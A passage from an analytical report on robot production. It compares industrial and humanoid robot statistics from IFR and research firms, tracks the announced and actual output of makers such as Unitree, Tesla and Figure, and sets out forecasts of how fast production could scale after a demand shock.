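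Cumulative totals can also mislead when they cover different models. 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技人形机器人累计下线约18000台，2026上半年全球市占率31%* (2026) gives Unitree's cumulative output as 11,000 robots in May 2026 and 18,000 in August, and concludes that the company built 7,000 in between. But the May figure covers only the G1 model, while the August figure covers all of Unitree's two-legged humanoids. The 7,000 therefore includes all of the company's other two-legged humanoids, including any built before May.

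### Industrial robots

The longest-running statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, gives these installations for 2025:

| Country | Industrial robots installed | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
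| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% |

China accounted for 59% of robot installations in 2025 and almost all of the growth from 2024. IFR's *World Robotics 2025* put world installations in 2024 at 542,076, of which about 295,000 were in China. The rest of the world therefore installed about 247,000 robots in 2024 and about the same number in 2025.

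These figures count robots in the country where they are installed, not where they are made. Chinese suppliers installed 195,000 robots in China, about a third of the world total, and IFR counts their exports under the countries that received them. Installations in China grew by 27% for foreign suppliers and 15% for Chinese suppliers, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

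Most major suppliers report their data directly to IFR, according to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). National robotics associations supply data for missing companies and help check the figures. IFR aims to count installations but also accepts shipments, so some robots counted as installed may be in transit or in a warehouse. An industrial robot must be an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes, suitable for more than one application. If a company mounts an arm on a self-driving platform, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

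Nobody counts the robots in use. Japan's association supplies its own figure, and for other countries IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations:

stock at end of 2025 = installations in 2014 + 2015 + … + 2025

The stock rose by about 420,000 robots, or 9%, from 4.66 million to about 5.08 million, while companies installed about 600,000. The calculation therefore removed roughly 180,000 robots that had reached the age limit, whether or not they had stopped working. Müller cites a study from 2000 in which the average service life appeared closer to 15 years, which would add perhaps half a million robots to the stock. But Müller expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five years, and five years of installations at the 2025 rate total only 3 million. The installation figures are therefore more reliable for forecasting than the stock figures.

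### Service robots

IFR's service-robot figures are much less complete. Sales of professional service robots rose 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, according to the federation's announcement, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of the robots sold. Sales of consumer robots rose 37% to almost 34.2 million.

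The figures cover 238 suppliers, and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so true sales are probably higher. For the previous edition, IFR (2025) invited more than 900 companies to take part and added data from desk research. The sample changes every year, so differences between editions partly reflect which companies answered, and IFR strongly discourages comparing them. IFR asks each company for two years of sales at once, which should make the growth rates within one edition more reliable.

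### Epoch AI's estimates by type of robot

IFR divides robots mainly by use. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate production by physical form. The last column shows the yearly growth factor, calculated from their doubling times as 2^(12 / doubling time in months).

| Form | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Growth per year |
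|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0× |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3× |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 1.3× |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | 1.2× |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09× |

The figures for arms and wheeled robots are close to IFR's counts of industrial and consumer robots, although the categories don't match exactly. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. IFR's forecast of 806,000 industrial robots in 2029 would mean a doubling time of about nine and a half years, slightly longer than in Epoch AI's trend for arms.

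Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one. Customers use quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese makers have cut prices to more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics. Humanoid production started from a few hundred units, and doubling such a small number is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so the trend is weak evidence of demand for a robot that could do useful work. Denain and Rivière call the current growth "probably anomalous".

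### Five counts of the same half-year

Several organisations have counted the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. China Daily's *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* (2026) gives the total from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) gives Counterpoint's total, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a third firm's. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports a figure from a Chinese industry alliance, and 廖 reports one from a national industry group headed by Zhang Feng.

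| Who counted | Humanoids shipped | AgiBot's share of the count | Unitree's share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | – |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – | – |
| Zhang Feng's industry group | over 40,000, China only | – | – |

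The counts may differ partly because the organisations define a humanoid differently. Counterpoint includes wheeled models, while Unitree leaves wheeled robots out of its production total. IFR counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, less than half of Epoch AI's production estimate, because it included only robots taller than 140 centimetres and intended for uses beyond research and entertainment. The height limit excludes small models such as Unitree's G1.

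Counterpoint's total is about 2,900 higher than Smart Analytics Global's, and the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, account for about 2,400 of that difference. The firms evidently disagree mainly about how many robots those two shipped, so adding a few small makers wouldn't reconcile the totals. IDC counts fewer AgiBot robots than Counterpoint but about 4,000 more from all other makers combined, which suggests that it covers more makers or uses a broader definition.

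The industry group's count of 40,000 is the hardest to explain. Even by Counterpoint's higher figures, AgiBot and Unitree shipped only about 17,000 robots, so other Chinese makers would have had to ship the remaining 23,000. Counterpoint's third-largest maker, Galbot, shipped just over 1,100. Unless there are about 20 more makers of that size, the group must be counting other kinds of machine or counting at a different point. 廖 warns against comparing the group's figure with an earlier report's 14,400 Chinese shipments for the whole of 2025, because neither source disclosed its method.

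The reported Chinese share varies too, from 97% in Smart Analytics Global's count to 77.9% in IDC's. Smart Analytics Global counts robots from Chinese makers, while IDC may count robots delivered in China. If so, both figures could be right, and about a fifth of the robots would have been delivered outside China.

Common definitions would help forecasters more than another estimate. In February 2026, IFR began a survey of humanoid makers that uses a written definition and covers 2025. If it repeats the survey with the same definition, forecasters will be able to compare the figures from year to year.

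### Testing the six-month doubling

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 gives a prediction for the following half-year. If output doubles every six months, the second half of 2025 produced twice as many humanoids as the first. The year's 16,000 then divides into about 5,300 and 10,700, and the first half of 2026 should bring

2 × 10,700 ≈ 21,000

The three research firms' counts, from 19,100 to nearly 25,000, lie on both sides of this. Growth over the year to the first half of 2026 gives a second test, which doesn't depend on the 16,000:

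doubling time = 12 months × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global's count of 5,100 shipments for the first half of 2025, so shipments grew 3.7-fold and doubled every 6.3 months. Counterpoint's growth figure of nearly 300% implies a doubling time of just over six months, and IDC's 432% implies five months. Shipments aren't the same as production, but the two differed by only about 4% at Unitree in 2025, too little to affect the result.

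The trend therefore held until mid-2026, at least on the three counts with a comparable figure for the previous year. Forecasts for the rest of 2026 differ on whether it continued. Smart Analytics Global projects 60,000 for the year, which leaves about 41,000 for the second half, another doubling from the first half. Counterpoint expects "over 50,000", which could mean as few as 28,000 in the second half, about a quarter more than in the first.

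Unitree's latest results look more like a slowdown, though one quarter from one company isn't enough to tell. *宇树上市首份季报* (Z Finance, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier but 8.8% lower than in the second quarter. Unitree may still have shipped more humanoids, because revenue also includes quadrupeds and, according to *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026), prices of some humanoids are falling.

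### Output of the main makers

AgiBot, based in China, overtook Unitree in the first half of 2026 to become the largest maker by shipments. Its humanoids include full-size, half-size and wheeled models.

Unitree says it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August 2026. It built 5,716 of them in 2025, which leaves about 12,300 for 2026 and the years before 2025. Epoch AI's trend implies that all the world's makers together built about 5,000 humanoids in 2023 and 2024, so Unitree must have built between about 7,000 and 12,000 in the first seven and a half months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

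Some of these robots may still be unsold. 甲子光年's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026) reports that the value of Unitree's inventories rose 82% in the first half of 2026 and UBTECH's rose 71%. Inventories can also include parts and other products, so these increases can't be converted into a number of unsold humanoids.

Unitree plans to make many more robots than it does now. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) describes a planned factory that could make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year and would take two years to build.

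According to *优必选，追上了宇树？* (王, 2026), UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. This is close to Counterpoint's estimate of about 1,000. Company accounts can rarely confirm a research firm's figure in this way. UBTECH opened a factory with capacity for 10,000 robots in August and, according to 杨, now expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S models in 2026. Even if all 921 were Walker S models, the company would need to ship more than 4,000 in the second half.

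The shipment counts give only an upper limit on how many humanoids Tesla and Figure shipped. If Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of 19,100 humanoids, all other makers together shipped fewer than 600. Robots that a company keeps for its own factories or tests may not count as shipments, so Tesla and Figure could have built more than that.

### Who buys humanoids

Counterpoint divides the first half's shipments by use:

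| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows; research, education and data collection | over 60% |
| Guiding visitors and shoppers | about 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% |

Smart Analytics Global's breakdown seems very different, with "industrial and commercial" uses making up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. The two breakdowns may not conflict, because a robot rented to dance at a shopping centre is arguably in commercial use. But taking the 70% to mean factory work would greatly overestimate how many humanoids do it.

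More than 300 AgiBot robots perform and lead tours at a theme park in Hengqin, and 100 work as shopping guides in ASDA supermarkets. AgiBot's wheeled G2 robot tests tablets on a production line in Nanchang. UBTECH sells more to industry, including carmakers and electronics factories.

Some of the demand for robots comes from efforts to improve them. UBTECH's orders include data centres for training robots, and the Chinese maker Leju supplies humanoids to centres that record training data. Such purchases could fall once developers have enough recordings, or if they switch to cheaper sources of data such as handheld grippers and human video.

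Humanoids are used mainly for shows and research and have not yet entered production work on a large scale, according to *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin (杜, 2026). Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, describes their use as exploratory, with companies running pilots. IFR says that many applications still need teleoperation and that the business case in industry remains weak.

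Based on Counterpoint's shares, manufacturers and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 rate, factories install about 300,000 conventional industrial robots in six months, or roughly 75 for every humanoid.

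## How fast robot production could grow

Customers buy most humanoids for shows and research, so recent growth in output is weak evidence of how fast factories could respond if robots became useful workers. Denain and Rivière estimate output in a scenario where robots become able to do most manual jobs within a few years, so that demand jumps and money is no obstacle. One estimate is based on how quickly production of other goods grew after a sudden rise in demand, and the other on the factories and parts that robots would need.

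### Production surges in wartime

The historical cases come mainly from the Second World War and the war in Ukraine. For each one, Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth in output before and after demand jumped. The last column shows the growth rate after the jump divided by the rate before it.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
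| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

From the cases they consider most comparable, Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. This range leaves out the highest and lowest values in the table. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, and even with heavy government spending, building the industry took four years. They also report that drone production rose from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, which is hard to reconcile with the drone figure of 32% growth a year.

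Quadruped output has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. A shock of this size would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

The method works less well for humanoids, whose output is already growing about fourfold a year, faster than US fighter production grew during the war. Multiplying the humanoid growth rate by 2.2 would give almost ninefold growth a year, about twice the highest rate in the table. Denain and Rivière avoid this by assuming that humanoid growth slows before the shock.

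War production is an imperfect comparison in other ways. Wartime governments could order car factories to make military vehicles, and they bought everything the factories made. A robot company has to persuade suppliers to invest, and those suppliers may remember that military production collapsed once the wars ended. On the other hand, a robot that could replace much of the world's manual labour would have a far larger market than tanks did. Denain and Rivière leave open whether their cases are optimistic or pessimistic. Their sample probably leans towards optimism, because it leaves out industries that failed to respond to a jump in demand.

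Humanoid designs are also still changing. The version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid now in production isn't the one the company plans to sell, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). A factory that retools for each new version will increase output more slowly than one that makes the same product for years.

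### Factories, floor space and staff

The second method starts with the time it takes to build a factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière take six to nine months as the best case in China, where 10 to 12 months is more common, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant can be quicker. Ford switched its Louisville plant from combustion to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

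Tesla has since provided a direct test by replacing its Model S and X lines in Fremont, California, with an Optimus line. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reported in April that the last cars would leave the line in early May and that Elon Musk expected robot production to start in late July or August. Tesla's second-quarter update confirmed that construction began after the car lines were removed. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reported that Tesla announced the first production-quality robots on 21 October. The conversion took less than six months, slightly faster than Denain and Rivière's range of six to ten months, although the line was still far from full speed.

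A new plant in Texas is taking longer. Zhou (2026) reports in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* that the site had been cleared by late March and that most of the main steel frame was up by September.

For floor space, Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, the Oregon factory of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that it could really make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the 0.1 vehicles that car factories make. Ten million humanoids a year would then need

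10,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison with cars, because RoboFab has made only 150 to 500 robots a year. At that rate, 10 million robots would need at least 1.4 billion square feet.

Denain and Rivière estimate that building the 20 plants would take 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. They note that RoboFab's staffing plan implies a higher figure. RoboFab plans 500 staff for its 70,000 square feet, which scales to almost 800,000 people for 110 million square feet. Large plants should need fewer workers per robot, but probably not six times fewer without much more automation. Finding 800,000 workers would be possible in a country as large as China, but training them all within a year would be difficult.

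### The reducer limit

Most of a humanoid's parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, so a million humanoids would hardly affect the market. The tightest limit comes from reducers, the precision gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint and trade speed for turning force. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

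| Type of reducer | Typical use | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Load-bearing joints such as the thighs | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and other tight spaces | about 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the output of 2025. Two types of reducer would both run short at that level, so makers would have to expand production of both to exceed it. The true limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that humanoids get every reducer in the world, including those that other industries now use.

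More dexterous hands would lower it much further. Denain and Rivière put Tesla's current design at roughly 50 actuators per hand and say that hands of this kind could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. If all 100 hand actuators needed a strain wave reducer, each humanoid would use 112 of them, and current output would be enough for only

12,000,000 / 112 ≈ 107,000 humanoids a year

Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing production lines may not be able to make them. According to 易, Tesla's executives called the hand the hardest part of the hardware, partly because of its custom gears. But many warehouse and light manufacturing jobs don't require such hands, and a simple gripper can do precise work with good software.

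Reducer makers can expand because the parts need micrometre tolerances but no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible with one. Thirtyfold growth in three years means tripling every year, slightly faster than US fighter production grew in wartime. The count of physical limits therefore also depends on an assumption about how fast an industry can grow.

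Other parts would soon become scarce too. Current output would supply enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million. Denain and Rivière think these figures are probably too low, because few manufacturers publish their output.

### A demand shock at the end of 2027

To compare the two methods, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year and output doubles every nine months. That starting rate looks reasonable, because extending the 2026 shipment forecasts at the same pace gives 180,000 to 260,000.

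A nine-month doubling time means 2.52-fold growth a year. Applying the historical acceleration for three years gives

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

which Denain and Rivière round to 10–30 million. Their ranges for yearly production rates at the end of 2030 are:

| Robot | Historical method | Limits: clearly achievable | Limits: plausible | Limits: high end |
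|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Most of the gap for humanoids comes from the first year. Under the historical method, growth accelerates immediately, but new factories would take much of 2028 to build. If output followed its earlier trend in 2028 and accelerated only in 2029 and 2030, the historical method would give about 6 to 15 million humanoids, close to the plausible range from the physical limits.

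The result also depends on using acceleration instead of the growth rates themselves. At the wartime growth rate for Soviet tanks, humanoid output would reach only 1.4 million a year by the end of 2030. It would reach 4.4 million at the rate for US fighters and 18 million at the rate for US tanks. If output kept doubling every nine months with no shock, it would reach 3.2 million. That is more than Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable with a shock, so extending the current trend is not a cautious forecast.

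### Todd's billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, arrives at a far higher number. Todd suggests that car factories could switch to robots, as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War, and compares the two products by weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

The 50% allows for losses in conversion. Todd rounds the result to a billion robots a year and thinks the industry could reach it in under five years. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, that would require production to grow tenfold every year, about twice the rate of wartime synthetic rubber. Without converting car plants, it would take 17 years if production doubled every year, as Tesla's did in many years.

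Demand on this scale depends on cheap robots. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would then reduce a $100,000 robot to

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

In other industries, costs fall by 5% to 40% with each doubling of production. A 5% rate would give a price of about $60,000 and a 40% rate about $600, so the choice of 20% largely determines the forecast. Todd expects the price to fall further, perhaps to $2,000, because a humanoid needs about a tenth of the material in a car. The full cost of running a robot could then be below 20 cents an hour.

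Some of the savings come from moulding parts instead of cutting them. Figure's *BotQ*, about the company's humanoid factory, reports that parts that used to take more than a week to cut by machine now take under 20 seconds in steel moulds. The moulds are expensive, so they pay off only at high volume.

Todd's estimate relies on weight, which may be the wrong measure. A car plant could make about nine robots for every car by weight, but only about 0.9 by Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures. At that rate, all the world's car plants could make only about 80 million humanoids a year. A billion humanoids would also need 2,000 times the current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Todd acknowledges that a part such as a sensor could become the bottleneck and asks readers with manufacturing experience whether the conversion is feasible.

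Tesla's experience suggests that parts are the harder problem. In an earnings call transcribed by AllMind, Musk said that electric cars could use existing suppliers for wheels, mirrors and glass, but that with Optimus "there is no supply chain." Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself.

Tesla's Fremont factory could still provide evidence for Todd's conversion rate. Tesla built just over 610,000 Model S and X cars there over 14 years, or about 44,000 a year, and has designed the new line to make a million robots a year. If Tesla reaches that target, it will make more than 20 robots for each car it used to make. The average understates how many cars the old lines could have made, but the gap is large enough for the comparison to be informative.

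### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers what happens once robots can do all physical work, including building more robots and the factories that make them. AI systems would plan and manage the work.

Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. US manufacturers produced $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of physical capital they used, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace. It would do $240,000 of work a year and earn back its $100,000 cost in five months, but its earnings would also have to cover new factories, which raises the estimate to about a year. Forethought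 describes both estimates as rough, and its appendix ends with a looser estimate on the "order of a few years".

A one-year doubling is slower than current growth in humanoid output, but it applies to the whole stock of robots and the machinery that makes them, and it would speed up as costs fell. Forethought expects the stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the middle value, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the following three three months each. Robot numbers would then grow about 500-fold in five and a quarter years. If it takes five doublings, they would grow only 32-fold in five years. Todd's 20% cost fall nearly matches the middle value, since three such falls roughly halve the cost.

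Growth would be slower if one type of machine stayed expensive, because that would delay every new factory. A shortage of reducers could slow growth unless robots could build reducer factories as easily as everything else.

The estimates differ mainly in these assumptions:

| | Denain and Rivière | Todd | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on output | New factories and precision parts | Weight of material that car plants can process | Time for machines to reproduce their own value |
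| Who runs production | People | Existing car makers, perhaps with AI help | AI and robots |
| Result | 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible, three years after the shock | About a billion a year in under five years | Robot stock doubles in about a year, then faster |

All three estimates assume that robots can already do most or all human physical work. They cover how fast production could grow after that breakthrough, but not when it might happen.

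### Announced capacity and actual output

Existing factories have so far made only a small fraction of the output their owners announced. Agility Robotics said in 2023 that RoboFab would be able to make hundreds of its Digit humanoids in the first year and eventually more than 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière estimate production at 150 to 500 a year, at most 5% of that eventual figure.

Agility has had little demand for more robots so far. It had Digits at nine customer sites and $1.8 million of sales in 2025 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). That would pay for about 18 robots at the $102,000 a year it plans to charge for its next model. It now plans for about 800 of the new robots in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030, so RoboFab could have spare capacity even then. Money should be less of a constraint, since Agility raised about $465 million when it listed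 in November, partly to increase production (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*).

Figure announced that the first line at its BotQ plant could make up to 12,000 robots a year, and set a goal of 100,000 over four years. That goal requires an average of 25,000 a year, more than twice the line's capacity. In a later post, Figure reports that it had delivered more than 350 robots and raised its pace from one a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At one an hour, a plant running day and night would make 8,760 robots a year. But it would also have made all 350 in about 15 days, so the hourly rate is a recent peak, not a sustained rate. Just over 80% of robots passed their final tests the first time, and the rest presumably needed repairs.

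Tesla's announced capacity is much larger. In *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, Owens (2026) reports that most of the Fremont line was in place by October and that Musk expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach a million robots a year. Tesla published no output figure, but according to Lambert, it made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, and kept most of them for testing, training and data collection. Suppliers struggled to maintain quality at higher volumes.

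| Plant | Announced capacity per year | Latest known output |
|---|---|---|
| Agility's RoboFab | over 10,000 | 150–500 a year |
| Figure's BotQ | 12,000 | over 350 in total, at up to one an hour |
| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million | several hundred a week |
| Tesla, Texas | 10 million | none, under construction |

If "several hundred" means 300 a week, Fremont was running at less than 2% of its planned 20,000 a week and would need to increase output 67-fold, or about six doublings. In early December, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gave Musk's latest date for large-scale production. Reaching the full rate by around the fourth quarter of 2027 would mean doubling output about every two and a half months from August 2026. New production lines can grow this quickly at first, and Tesla's output rose about tenfold between the second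 quarter and August, but sustaining that pace gets harder as output grows. If Optimus used as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as Denain and Rivière's simple humanoid, Fremont alone would also need twice the world's current output of them.

Chinese makers such as UBTECH also have spare capacity, and *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) describes mass production in China as running ahead of proven demand. Because of this spare capacity, announced figures are a poor forecast of output, but output could rise sooner after a demand shock. Even if RoboFab can make at most the 6,000 robots a year that Denain and Rivière consider realistic, it could increase its output at least 12-fold without a new building, provided that suppliers could deliver the parts.
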